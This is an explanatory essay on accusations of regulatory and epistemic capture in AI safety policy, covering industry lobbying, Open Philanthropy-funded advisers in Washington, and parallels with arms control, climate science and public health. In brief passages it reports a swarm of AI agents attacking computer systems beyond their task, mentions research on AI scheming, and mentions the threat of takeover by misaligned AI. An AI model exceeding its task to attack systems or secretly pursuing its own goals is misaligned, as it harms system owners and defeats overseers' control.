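Birhane and colleagues identify 11 recurring narratives, and none is a warning that AI itself is dangerous. Nearly all are reasons to have fewer rules, later rules or voluntary ones. This is evidence of corrosive influence, but the industry exerted most of it by talking about growth and bureaucracy. For example, Birhane and colleagues report that the Commission later took up the industry's call to "simplify" the AI Act before it was fully in force. That call differs from the argument about extinction that Kayser-Bril blames.

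### Comparisons with tobacco and oil

Birhane and colleagues based their list partly on studies of tobacco, oil and pharmaceutical companies. Oil companies have endowed university posts, sat on academic boards and advised on courses. AI companies pay academics who hold joint appointments, fund doctoral students and sponsor the main conferences on algorithmic harm, including the one where Birhane and colleagues presented their paper. AI companies also control much of the computing power and data that researchers need, whereas climate scientists could measure the atmosphere without an oil company's help.

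They borrow two remedies from tobacco control: separating public from private interests, and setting binding rules for meetings between officials and industry. They admit that campaigns against all three industries have often fallen short.

The comparison is weaker on what the companies said about danger, because the leaders of AI companies have publicised the worst case. Kayser-Bril recounts that the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 to discuss the evidence that smoking was harmful. They decided to call for more research instead of attacking the findings directly, and other industries copied them. Even the nuclear power industry, which had real catastrophes to worry about, always played down either their likelihood or their severity.

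Manufacturing doubt is fairly safe for a company, because it can keep selling for as long as people remain unsure. Publicising a product's risks is riskier, because frightened voters may demand a ban, and a company that has called its product dangerous will find it harder to tell a court that it could not have known. The evidence of intent also differs. Lawsuits eventually uncovered internal documents showing what tobacco executives knew, but Kayser-Bril cites nothing comparable for AI. He thinks a secret plan unlikely and suggests that executives simply noticed that the story was effective.

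The closest equivalent to the cigarette companies' call for more research is the argument, described by Yew and Judge, that laws should wait because the science of testing is immature. Technology companies also still dispute the evidence of harm directly. Kayser-Bril notes that in a March 2026 trial over addictive design, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence against their products was too weak. An industry invites suspicion when it is certain about future harm but doubts that its products cause harm now. But Meta is not one of the companies that have led the warnings about catastrophe.

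### The proposals of 2026

Both charges can be tested against what companies asked for in 2026. The first public call that year for a slowdown came from employees of AI companies, more than 1,100 of whom signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

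Amodei's essay followed in September. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, but he gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply from Altman, who agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI. Musk also responded favourably.

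The letter is some evidence against the idea that executives invented the alarm to exclude rivals, because employees acted before their leaders did and shared tools for pacing would not obviously favour any one company. The evidence is not decisive, since many employees own shares in these companies. Sincerity is also a limited defence, because the bank regulators Kwak studied were often sincere.

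The request for an antitrust waiver fits Sacks's charge best, since it would have given the companies legal protection that most industries lack. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Days earlier, Sacks had told the companies to agree among themselves, without a waiver, not to build superintelligence. The lawsuit does not prove that a cartel exists, but it shows that the companies might face legal action if they followed his advice.

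The companies also differed on the waiver. Amodei had asked for a narrow one, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for it. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could reduce the legal risk of safety talks without giving the companies immunity.

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough"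 and said it would rewrite it. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

A company that hoped to use strict licensing against its competitors would be unlikely to have drafted this bill. The bill is much better evidence for the opposite charge, that companies warn about AI's risks in public and ask for lenient laws in private. AI safety advocates were the ones who objected to it, which shows why critics should not treat them and AI companies as one interest group.

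Anthropic then moved towards supporting stricter rules. In January, Amodei had said that legislation should begin with transparency about companies' safety practices (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he was proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles in all, including a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Under this limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

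Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The plan targets frontier companies, so it would spare most of the start-ups he had said he wanted to protect. The waiting period would also bind the leading company first, which might give others time to catch up. His objection is stronger when applied to developers just behind the leaders, including those that release open models, because they would face the same evaluators and delays with less money to pay for them.

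Anthropic's position became stricter as the year went on, which counts against the view that companies are only trying to replace law with voluntary standards. However, the November essay sets out principles, and the leaked bill showed how much a company can give away when it turns principles into legal text. The wording Anthropic lobbies for in a final bill will be better evidence than either essay.

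### Evidence that businesses send to regulators

Companies might also capture regulators by supplying most of the technical evidence that officials see. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. When an American agency proposes a rule or requests information, it opens a docket, a public file to which anyone can submit comments. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments from 40 AI-related dockets at ten agencies and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

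Businesses cited less evidence than any other kind of organisation, and only individuals cited less. In comments of equal length, trade associations included 1.7 times as many citations as businesses, and universities 2.4 times as many. Government bodies and civil society groups fell between trade associations and universities. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

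Businesses cited their own work in about half of their comments, a rate that did not differ reliably from that of other groups. Across all groups, 38 organisations accounted for 55 per cent of self-citations, and 13 of these were civil society groups, compared with ten businesses. In an exploratory analysis, 64 per cent of businesses' citations of their own research were to papers that had not yet been through peer review, compared with 38 per cent for universities.

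These findings weaken the claim that companies use public comments to overwhelm agencies with technical material. Wei and colleagues' interviewees had hardly raised that concern either. The findings are also hard to reconcile with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which Tran and colleagues suspect may be a way to delay regulation.

The study provides less evidence about other forms of influence. Trade associations often represent the same businesses, and they cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate, so companies may leave the detailed argument to them. The business category covers firms of all kinds, not just AI developers. The many "websites" that businesses cited may include companies' technical reports, in which case the study understates the evidence businesses offered. Tran and colleagues could not measure whether any citation affected a regulator,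 because many of the dockets have not led to a rule.

Public comments are also only one way to influence policy. Tran and colleagues accept that the industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress, and the witness list for the Senate hearings supports their point about testimony. A company can also influence officials by withholding what it knows about its models, which a count of citations would not detect. Because the study did not record what the commenters argued for, it cannot show how often companies warned of catastrophe, or whether they did so to ask for more regulation or less.

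## The charge that a donor-funded network carried its beliefs into government

Other critics focus more on who advises officials than on what AI companies tell regulators. They argue that a small network tied to effective altruism, and financed largely by one foundation, put its people and priorities into government before anyone had properly tested its claims. The foundation, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

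Some of these critics describe an ideological takeover. When the US centre made the safety researcher Paul Christiano its head of AI safety in 2024, The Federalist's *Biden's AI executive order embraces radical ideology over innovation* (2024) called the appointment part of an "infiltration" of federal agencies by effective altruists. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) said of the Bletchley summit that the "weirdos have captured Westminster". In November 2025 Sacks called the network the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and claimed that its "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who estimates that a few donors have put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI (the risk that AI will end humanity or permanently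 ruin its prospects). The donors include Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, computer scientists who study AI's present-day harms, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from problems such as bias and the loss of privacy. Raji added that licensing AI developers, a policy that several people in the network favoured, would entrench the largest companies. Both spoke to Politico for *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an October 2023 investigation that traced the network's route into government.

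### From a think tank to the White House

Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a technology policy think tank, before it opened in 2019, and another $42 million in 2021. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. While there, he recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET to help write AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

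Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to the government. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it monthly, so the foundation was not paying for Buchanan's White House work. Buchanan became one of the main architects of limits on exports of advanced chips to China. In 2025 Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had been an early investor, urged the Trump administration to keep the limits.

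This is weak evidence that the network served Anthropic. The company's letter came after the policy, and national security hawks also supported chip controls, as the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* notes. Buchanan said he had complied with all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

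### Horizon fellows

Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work inside Congress and federal agencies. In 2022 it effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government, and set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. By October 2023 more than a dozen of them were working on AI in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Each of Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main partners on AI legislation had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced plans for AI licensing, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

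Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not draft laws on subjects where their backers might gain. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. An Open Philanthropy document from 2022 partly contradicts him on screening. In it, the foundation wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview.

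The host offices answered that the fellows worked for them. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said that senior aides always supervised its fellow and that the senator decided policy. Senator Todd Young's fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked mostly on a law that funds science and chip manufacturing. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plans.

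Supervision limits what a fellow can do, but a fellow who is the only person in an office with technical training can still influence which problems a senator hears about. The network's supporters and critics agreed that it had grown because Congress had so few people with that training. Other donors had filled the gap before Open Philanthropy did. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House science office.

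### RAND and the 2023 executive order

After leaving the White House, Matheny became head of RAND, one of America's oldest think tanks. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, which he put into a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10 million for biosecurity in May. In October it gave another $10.5 million, again to spend at Matheny's discretion, according to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. The table lists these and other grants to organisations that feature in the charge.

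| Date | Recipient | Sum | Part in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | Develops AI models; its head asked Congress for licensing in 2023 |
| 2019 and 2021 | CSET | $97 million | Matheny and Buchanan worked there before the White House |
| 2022 | Horizon | Nearly $3 million | Placed fellows in Congress and agencies |
| Late 2022 | Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Organised the May 2023 statement on extinction |
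| April, May and October 2023 | RAND | $26 million | Drafted material for the 2023 executive order |

In the month of the first gift to RAND, Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist who had worked in the Biden White House, emailed several policy groups a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. Alstott wrote that about 40 congressional staff from both parties had already seen it. He told recipients that it was not a RAND report and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman said this was because the plan was not yet final.

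President Biden signed the executive order on 30 October. Its fourth section required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. It also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that would house the US centre, to develop standards. In a letter issued through the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz investigated RAND's role in the order. Citing Politico, he wrote that RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the fourth section. He also found that the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee the month before Biden signed it. RAND's spokesman described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

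Some RAND employees were uneasy. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), Schreckinger interviewed Brendan Bordelon, the Politico reporter who had obtained a recording of a staff meeting about RAND's AI work. Bordelon did not think it unusual for experts to move between the White House and a think tank, but he said people worried about these experts' link to an ideological movement that was itself associated with the leading AI companies. RAND said its rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis.

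The drafts are better evidence of influence than the grants. They show that RAND helped write the order, but not that Open Philanthropy's money changed what RAND wrote. Matheny and Alstott had recently worked in the White House, so they had access to officials anyway, and the $10.5 million gift came in the same month as the order. The order also required reports instead of the licences Alstott had proposed in April. It had separate sections on workers, privacy and civil rights, which counts against the fear that long-term risk would crowd out everything else. Cruz's letter also wrongly calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI.

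Some members of Congress shared the complaint that government acted before anyone had tested the network's claims. In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee warned NIST about a possible research partnership with RAND, as Politico reported in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. They wanted recipients of federal money for AI safety research to meet the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers. NIST replied that it had made no decision and was considering a competitive process.

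### Advisers in Britain

There is less public evidence of the same route in Britain. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in Downing Street (Perrigo, 2025, *Ground zero for AI safety*). Politico's October investigation said that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI, but gave no names or sums.

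Critics have since pointed to Matt Clifford, who advised Sunak on AI and in September 2026 joined Anthropic, where Sunak also has a role. In openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, the campaigner Tom Darling called such moves a "'soft' yet insidious corruption of public life". Clifford said he was joining because Anthropic took seriously people's desire for control over how AI is used. After a backlash, he agreed to step down as chair of a public research agency that funds AI work.

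This is a reason to worry about companies hiring people with political connections, but it is poor evidence that effective altruists captured British policy in 2023. Darling does not connect either man with the movement, and a job taken three years later does not show what an adviser believed at the time.

### The donors' ties to AI companies

The charges against the network and the companies overlap because they involve some of the same people. In 2016, a year before Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. In September 2023, Matheny joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the foundation's grantmaking on AI governance and recommended the April gift to RAND, was on Anthropic's board by October 2023.

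The network also has family ties. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and used to share a home with Dario Amodei. Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

The people involved denied acting for financial gain. Moskovitz promised to put any return on the Anthropic investment into philanthropy. In 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Open Philanthropy said its grant to OpenAI was for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". These answers address financial ties better than ties of marriage and friendship, the kind that matter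 most in Kwak's account of cultural capture.

The network and the companies did not always agree on licensing, which is evidence against the claim that the network was working for them. Matheny and Alstott recommended licensing and Altman wanted it, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to the donors, therefore disagreed with Matheny and Alstott's think tank, which the donors were funding. Open Philanthropy argued that rules for the most advanced models would fall hardest on rich companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many experts disputed this.

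### How the community forms its beliefs

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, offer an explanation of the network's growth that does not assume a secret plan. They studied how the community recruits people and produces knowledge, and concluded that the two activities reinforce each other. They call the group an epistemic community, meaning that its members share values and methods of producing knowledge. This definition is looser than Haas's.

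They looked at four kinds of activity:

- online forums and career advice, which bring in newcomers and steer them towards jobs;
- forecasting, in which members estimate when AI will reach some level of ability and what might follow;
- safety research, much of which members discuss on the same forums;
- prize competitions, which offer money for work on a chosen question.

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a reading group, finds the forums and decides to work on AI risk, then takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading safety research online. As people like this spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, they take the community's ideas with them. A large amount of money from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund sped up the process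 in 2022. The fund closed within a year, when FTX went bankrupt, but the community carried on.

A shared vocabulary helps the ideas spread. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace much of it to two small organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The two groups popularised terms such as "alignment", which means making AI act in accordance with human values, though only a minority of their members had a background in technical AI research. Some of the slang reached the Senate. The Daily Beast reported in 2024 that Schumer had asked guests at a forum for their "p(doom)", a numerical estimate, based mostly on personal judgement, of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

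The study is limited evidence of capture. Ahmed and colleagues describe one community in detail and deliberately leave out parallel ones, such as researchers in AI ethics, so they cannot show that AI safety is more closed than other fields. They document the spread of the community's ideas but do not trace a particular policy to them. A community that recruits through forums and prizes could also be right about the danger, because how people came to hold a belief does not determine whether it is true.

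### From funding to judgement

A donor can influence expert advice by changing experts' minds or by paying people who already agree. The second is more likely here, since many grant recipients were already worried about AI. Such grants need not corrupt anyone's judgement, but officials may hear one view much more often than its support among experts would justify. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reports that more than half a dozen sceptical researchers said this was happening in Congress.

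Bordelon also described a "chilling effect". Open Philanthropy funded so many organisations that he found it difficult to get Washington policy experts to criticise the focus on existential risk on the record. This is the best argument for epistemic capture, since it would explain why officials heard less dissent than there was. It is hard to check, because people who keep quiet leave no record of what they would have said.

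One could test the inference by comparing experts' views before and after they received grants, or by comparing grantees' views with those of similar experts who received none. Neither Politico nor Cruz made these comparisons. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of the field's funding and publications, offers some indirect evidence. It finds that research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as its grants would predict, so researchers in that area were plainly not just following grants. In AI governance, however, funding outpaced publications, which fits the critics' suspicion that donors were paying for policy work before there was much research behind it. The analysis also finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, so the field's dependence on one donor was already falling when Politico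 investigated it.

Officials did hear other views and contrary evidence. Raji attended a Senate forum on AI in September 2023, and civil rights groups held their own briefing on Capitol Hill that month. Venkatasubramanian had co-written the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. However, the shortage of technical staff makes it doubtful how well officials could judge the evidence.

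The network's members also disagree with one another. *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI* draws on 17 interviews. It reports that opposition to the field's standard views, including the view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, was greater than the interviewer had expected. Raji, by contrast, called the network's ideology "homogenous". Both may be right, since people can disagree about how AI will become dangerous while agreeing that the danger deserves priority.

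Sacks's claim that donors manufactured public distrust is the weakest part of the charge. He cited polling in which 83 per cent of respondents in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Many differences between the two countries could explain that gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors stress.

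Later events supported some of the network's concerns. In May 2026 Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era* reported that the Trump administration, which had attacked Biden's safety policies, was close to adopting many of them. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* explains that an executive order that year set up a classified government assessment of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. If officials who distrusted the network also came to want government testing, ties to the network cannot fully explain why governments want it. But the order deals with cyberattacks, a danger that had become visible by 2026. It gives much weaker support to the network's fears about extinction, which critics had called speculative in 2023.

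### Criticism from within the field

Some of the recent criticism comes from people close to AI safety. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that safety researchers escaped the slowness of universities by building their own institutions, but lost outside scrutiny by doing so. Coefficient Giving has spent more than $205 million on the transition to advanced AI since January 2024, and a small group of donors also pays for many of the programmes that train new researchers. Many researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area work, live and socialise together. Many of them share results on the AI Alignment Forum, which newcomers can join only by winning the trust of existing members, even if they work on alignment professionally.

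One practical reason for this is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. The drawback is that errors and duplication can go unnoticed. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability "rediscover" methods that already exist. Another group of researchers has compared work on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, to ape-language studies of 50 years ago, in which scientists who hoped for a result read too much into the animals' behaviour. The group noted that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the papers on scheming. The researchers want stricter evidence because they take the risk seriously.

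Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tried to measure the lack of outside checking with a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, third-party audit or external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks. The sample is tiny, Navaie coded it alone, and the study had no comparison group from other parts of AI research. A new paper can also rarely cite a replication of its own results. Navaie is preparing a study of at least 30 papers with a second coder.

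## The case that AI safety influence is ordinary expert advice

Defenders of AI safety researchers can accept most of the facts behind these charges and still deny that they show capture. Foundations paid for think tanks, the think tanks trained specialists, and some of the specialists took government posts and pressed for policies they already favoured. All of this happened in nuclear arms control too, and much of it in climate science and public health. If governments normally learn about technical dangers this way, critics need to show how AI safety's path to influence differs from that of the older fields.

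### From RAND to the ABM Treaty

The closest parallel is the influence that Adler traced from a few American institutions in the 1950s to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Many of the scientists had worked on radar at MIT or on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and the armed forces kept calling them back for short studies of military problems. In one of these studies, Project Charles, 20 or more physicists from MIT worked on defending North America against Soviet bombers. At RAND, which the US Air Force funded, the mathematician Albert Wohlstetter studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers, and later missiles, before they left the ground.

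Strategists at RAND, Harvard and MIT concluded from this work that neither side gains by striking first if each can still retaliate after an attack. An agreement should therefore protect both sides' ability to retaliate, even if that means keeping many of the weapons. The same reasoning counted against missile defences, because a country that could shield its cities might be tempted to attack, and its rival would build more missiles to get through the shield. The economist Thomas Schelling gave what Adler considers probably the best short statement of the theory, in a 1961 collection that grew out of discussions among these academics. According to Adler, most senior officers found such theories odd because they seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not even aim at Soviet forces.

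In 1961 members of the group joined the Kennedy administration. RAND analysts went to the Pentagon under Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and Jerome Wiesner of MIT became the president's science adviser. Wiesner had been staff director of a 1957 study of civil and missile defence, which persuaded him that it was "not really feasible to protect the American people" in a nuclear war. Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, also in 1961.

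The Soviet government still had to be persuaded. At technical talks in Geneva in 1958, Western delegates often said they expected to convince the Soviet side by logical argument, but they made little headway. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, gave scientists from both blocs a place to talk without negotiating. Wiesner attended one in Moscow a few weeks before he took office. American scientists presented the case against missile defence at another in 1964, but many Soviet participants thought it perverse to suggest that defending one's own people could be dangerous. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, reacted similarly when McNamara put the argument to him in 1967. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty that allowed each country only two missile defence sites.

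Adler concludes that a national group of experts produced the ideas, the American government chose them as its negotiating position, and the Soviets eventually shared them. His history is persuasive about how the experts reached policymakers, but it is weaker evidence of how much they changed policy, because both governments had other reasons to sign the treaty. Missile defences were expensive and might not have worked, and Soviet leaders had cause to fear that the American ones would be better.

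Several features of this history resemble what critics find suspicious in AI safety. No two nuclear-armed powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders' expectations depended on abstract theories and models that only a small group could produce. As Cross notes, the government chose these experts. They also had rivals, such as William Borden, who argued in a 1946 book that nuclear wars would be fought against military targets and could be won. Contemporary critics also attacked the strategists as an unaccountable elite, as in the 1965 book *The New Priesthood*.

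The critics of the 1960s were sometimes right, however. John McNaughton, a Harvard law professor who joined the Pentagon to work on arms control, later helped plan the bombing of North Vietnam. The fact that a route into government is ordinary does not mean it leads to good policy.

### The failure of 1945

The physicists who built the atomic bomb had great prestige but little say over its use. In 1944 Niels Bohr, the Danish Nobel laureate, urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project, hoping to prevent a postwar arms race. Churchill was hostile. Roosevelt told Bohr he agreed, but a month later he signed a secret note with Churchill that kept the project hidden and called for inquiries into Bohr's activities. The following summer Leo Szilard, who had first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, organised a petition against using the bomb on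 Japan without first offering terms of surrender. President Truman probably never saw it.

One explanation is that the scientists held no government office. They could ask for a meeting, but other people wrote the options and were present when leaders chose between them. By 1961 their successors held government posts and achieved much more. On this reading, experts who want politicians to act on a warning have to move into government, and critics who object to AI safety researchers doing so are objecting to effective advice.

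Other experts disagreed with Szilard. A panel of four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use, so officials could ignore the dissenters and still have scientific backing. They also had reasonable grounds for doing so, because knowing how to build a bomb does not make someone an authority on when to drop it or how to deal with Stalin. AI safety researchers' expertise is limited in the same way. It covers testing whether a model can design a pathogen, but not deciding how much economic growth a country should give up to reduce the risk.

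### Climate science and public health

Climate scientists relied more on international organisations than on posts in one government. The main organisations were the International Council of Scientific Unions, which linked national academies and scientific societies, and two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme. In October 1985 the three brought scientists from 29 countries to Villach, Austria. The participants concluded that the first half of the 21st century could bring a larger rise in global temperature than any in human history, and urged scientists and governments to work together on policy.

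The sponsors then set up a small advisory group of scientists. Private foundations helped pay for workshops in 1987 at which researchers and officials discussed targets for limiting warming. So a few experts, with donors' money, were recommending policy before most governments had a climate policy. The parallel with AI safety weakens after that, because governments, including a divided Reagan administration, wanted more control over the process and created the IPCC, whose members are states. The advisory group soon faded away.

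Few climate scientists have had much contact with politicians. Stoutenborough, Bromley-Trujillo and Vedlitz (2015), in *How to win friends and influence people*, report that officials rarely contact most American climate scientists, who are unlikely to initiate contact either. They also cite evidence that scientists' strongest ties are with the executive branch and that their ties with Congress tend to be temporary. An AI specialist on a fellowship in a senator's office therefore has closer contact with legislators than most climate scientists do. But this compares a selected few AI specialists with a whole profession, and some leading climate scientists have testified to Congress many times.

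Public health experts usually enter government as permanent employees of health ministries and disease control agencies, and laws give some of their judgements direct effect. In England, for example, the health service must normally fund a treatment within about three months of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommending it in a formal appraisal. No finding by an AI institute in Britain or the United States has comparable force.

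NICE is one product of a movement for health technology assessment, or judging whether a treatment is worth its cost. *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making* (Löblová, 2018) treats the movement as an epistemic community. The movement began in the 1970s, when hospitals started buying expensive new body scanners, and health economists, statisticians and clinicians met to work out how to assess them. They founded journals and international societies, and agreed that public money should pay only for treatments that were effective or cost-effective.

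Critics of AI safety would find Löblová's account of Poland familiar. Experts who supported health technology assessment ran workshops and training for officials in the health ministry and the public health insurer. Key members of the group then gained influence inside the ministry and convinced the minister that assessment would solve urgent problems, including how to comply with an EU directive on drug pricing. In the Czech Republic, a similar group pursued the same goal and failed. At EU level, supporters spent years in networks with precarious funding before the EU passed a law on joint assessments in 2021. Similar experts with the same beliefs thus had very different results, depending on whether politicians needed what they offered.

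Private donors have also been powerful in public health. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for a large share of the League of Nations' health work between the wars, and the Gates Foundation has long been among the WHO's largest funders. The Gates Foundation also provided most of the money for the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, whose estimates of death and disease many governments use. In 2007 the head of the WHO's malaria programme, Arata Kochi, complained in an internal memo that the foundation's dominance of malaria research was discouraging scientists from disagreeing with one another. Bordelon made almost the same complaint about Open Philanthropy and AI policy.

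The table compares the four fields.

| Field | Main funders | Main employers | Routes into government | Official bodies and their legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control | US armed forces and other federal agencies; some foundations | Weapons laboratories, RAND, universities | Military studies, presidential committees, political appointments | President's Science Advisory Committee: advice only. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency: advised the president and supported negotiations under a 1961 law |
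| Climate science | Government research budgets; foundations for some early workshops | Universities, public research agencies | Scientific unions, UN conferences, IPCC reports | IPCC: no power over policy. Britain's Climate Change Committee: ministers must consider its advice when they set carbon budgets |
| Public health | Governments; large private donors; drug companies for trials | Health ministries and agencies, universities, hospitals | Permanent jobs, advisory committees, training for officials | WHO: mostly advice. NICE: can oblige the health service to fund treatments. Drug regulators: can refuse approval |
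| AI safety | Coefficient Giving and a few other donors; AI companies; increasingly governments | AI companies, nonprofits, universities, public institutes | Jobs in institutes, fellowships, advisory panels, appointments | UK institute and US centre: testing and advice, no regulatory powers |

The table shows precedents in the other fields for all of AI safety's routes into government. But private companies and a few donors matter more as funders and employers in AI safety than in the other fields, and its official bodies are weaker.

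### Five conditions for influence

If AI safety is an ordinary expert community, it ought to gain and lose influence for the same reasons as others do. Cross condensed two decades of case studies into five kinds of condition under which experts are more persuasive:

- the issue is uncertain and politically prominent, or officials are unhappy with existing policy;
- the experts have access to the people who decide, and can anticipate what other parties want;
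- the field has respected numerical data, and the experts' aims fit the norms of existing institutions;
- the experts get involved early, or in the technical phase of a decision;
- their coalition has high professional standing, and is more united than its rivals.

Belfield applied these conditions to AI in 2020 and judged that all five broadly held. The assessment covered the wider AI community, so it is only a rough guide to AI safety. Belfield also worked at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, and so was assessing the community from the inside. Members had already contributed to more than 30 national and international AI strategies, which is considerable evidence of access. But Belfield expected opportunities for influence to shrink as the subject became less new and more political.

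Belfield's prediction about uncertainty, that the sense of crisis might fade, has turned out to be too cautious. In 2026 the heads of leading companies were themselves asking for a slower pace. Cross would warn against reading too much into this. She argues that uncertainty gives experts an opening but doesn't make them more likely to succeed, partly because governments are uncertain about almost everything.

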